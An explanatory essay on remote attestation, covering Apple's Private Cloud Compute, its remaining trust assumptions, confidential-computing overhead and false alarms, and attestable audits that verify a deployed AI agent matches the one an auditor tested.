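Even if a program is reproducible, a distant server may be running a different one. Remote attestation can show which program the server is running. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry association Trusted Computing Group, describes the usual procedure. The manufacturer gives each device a secret key and a certificate to authenticate it. The device signs statements about itself, including hashes of its software, and sends them with the certificate to a verifier. The verifier checks the statements against a policy and grants or withholds something based on the result. Security doesn't improve if the verifier only stores the result and nobody looks at it.

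Apple uses remote attestation for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple cannot use ordinary end-to-end encryption between users. Apple promises that nobody except the user can see the data, not even its own staff, and that the server deletes it after answering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can check much of this.

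Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, then inspects it again in the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in a protected part of the server's chip. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the server is running.

Apple also records a hash of every release in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. When an iPhone needs a server to process a request, it obtains a list of available servers and checks their certificates and signed hashes. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a release from the log can read it. The iPhone is the verifier, and it withholds the user's data from any server that fails the check.

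Other measures make it hard to single out a victim. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and the equipment Apple uses to distribute requests receives no information identifying the sender. Only a small group of servers can read each request. Someone who secretly took over one server would get a small share of requests but could not choose whose.

Apple also built the system to limit what its own staff can do. The servers have no remote command line and no general logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. As a result, engineers repairing a failing service can't use many of their usual tools, a drawback Apple doesn't quantify.

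### The trust that remains

Researchers can download the finished programs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute and run a version of the server software on a Mac. Apple pays rewards for reporting flaws, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that it also published a detailed security guide. But Apple promised to publish only some of the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system and have to analyse much of it as machine code, which is slow and requires rare skills.

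Apple may publish a release up to 90 days after entering it in the log. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although the log would keep the evidence. The Trusted Computing Group points out that such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects the software. The log does prevent an operator from later hiding that it used a malicious version.

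Users also rely on Apple to design the chips, issue the certificates and write the iPhone software that does the checking. Anyone who obtained the keys behind the certificates could make a false server look genuine. The guarantees also depend on physical security, and published attacks on protected hardware from several makers have weakened similar guarantees.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Where a component could leak users' data, hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must now attest to the software, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). An attacker would then have to defeat each manufacturer's hardware, which should be harder unless they share a weakness. Apple also keeps a permanent record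 of all the Google hardware in the service. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest users had less protection.

Protected hardware seems to slow AI models down only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. Yin co-founded Phala, which sells confidential computing, so an independent measurement would be useful.

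False alarms may be a bigger problem than the slowdown. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result can cause equipment worth millions to be rejected, and that large AI computers need nearly every part to work. If each chip in a 9,000-chip machine wrongly fails its check once in 100,000 starts, about 9% of the machine's starts will produce at least one false alarm. Operators who see many false alarms will also be tempted to ignore a real one.

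### Audits inside protected hardware

Remote attestation could help when a developer does not want to hand over its model and an auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that both load their material into protected hardware whose contents neither can read. The hardware runs the tests and signs the result together with the identity of the model and the test program. A public register holds the result, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

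The researchers built a prototype and ran common safety tests on Meta's openly released Llama-3.1. This shows that the method can work, but not yet that a developer would trust it with its most valuable model. Audits at AAL-4 would need something similar across a company's whole infrastructure.

Such a check would show whether the customer-records agent on sale is the one the auditor tested and certified. The signed message would have to cover the agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model's weights. Otherwise the vendor could add an e-mail tool after the audit and the hash would still match.

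If the auditor's thousand documents included no skilled attack, a signed result with a matching hash proves only that this exact model passed an inadequate test. *Toward High-Assurance AI* distinguishes claims about what a computer ran, claims about a limited property, and claims about safety in the real world. "This server is running version 4 with the mail filter switched on" is a claim about what ran, and remote attestation can support it. "The agent can't send mail outside the company" is a limited property, which needs a built-in limit or a proof. "Our customers' data is safe" is a claim about real-world safety, which also depends on the clerks, the backups and every other way the data could get out.

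The vendor that hosted the isolated agent on its own servers could use remote attestation to show the buyer which model and network software were running. Attestation could not show whether someone had plugged in another cable. The vendor could reduce that risk by using keys that only the buyer holds to encrypt all data leaving the protected hardware. Otherwise, the buyer would still need someone to inspect the servers in person.
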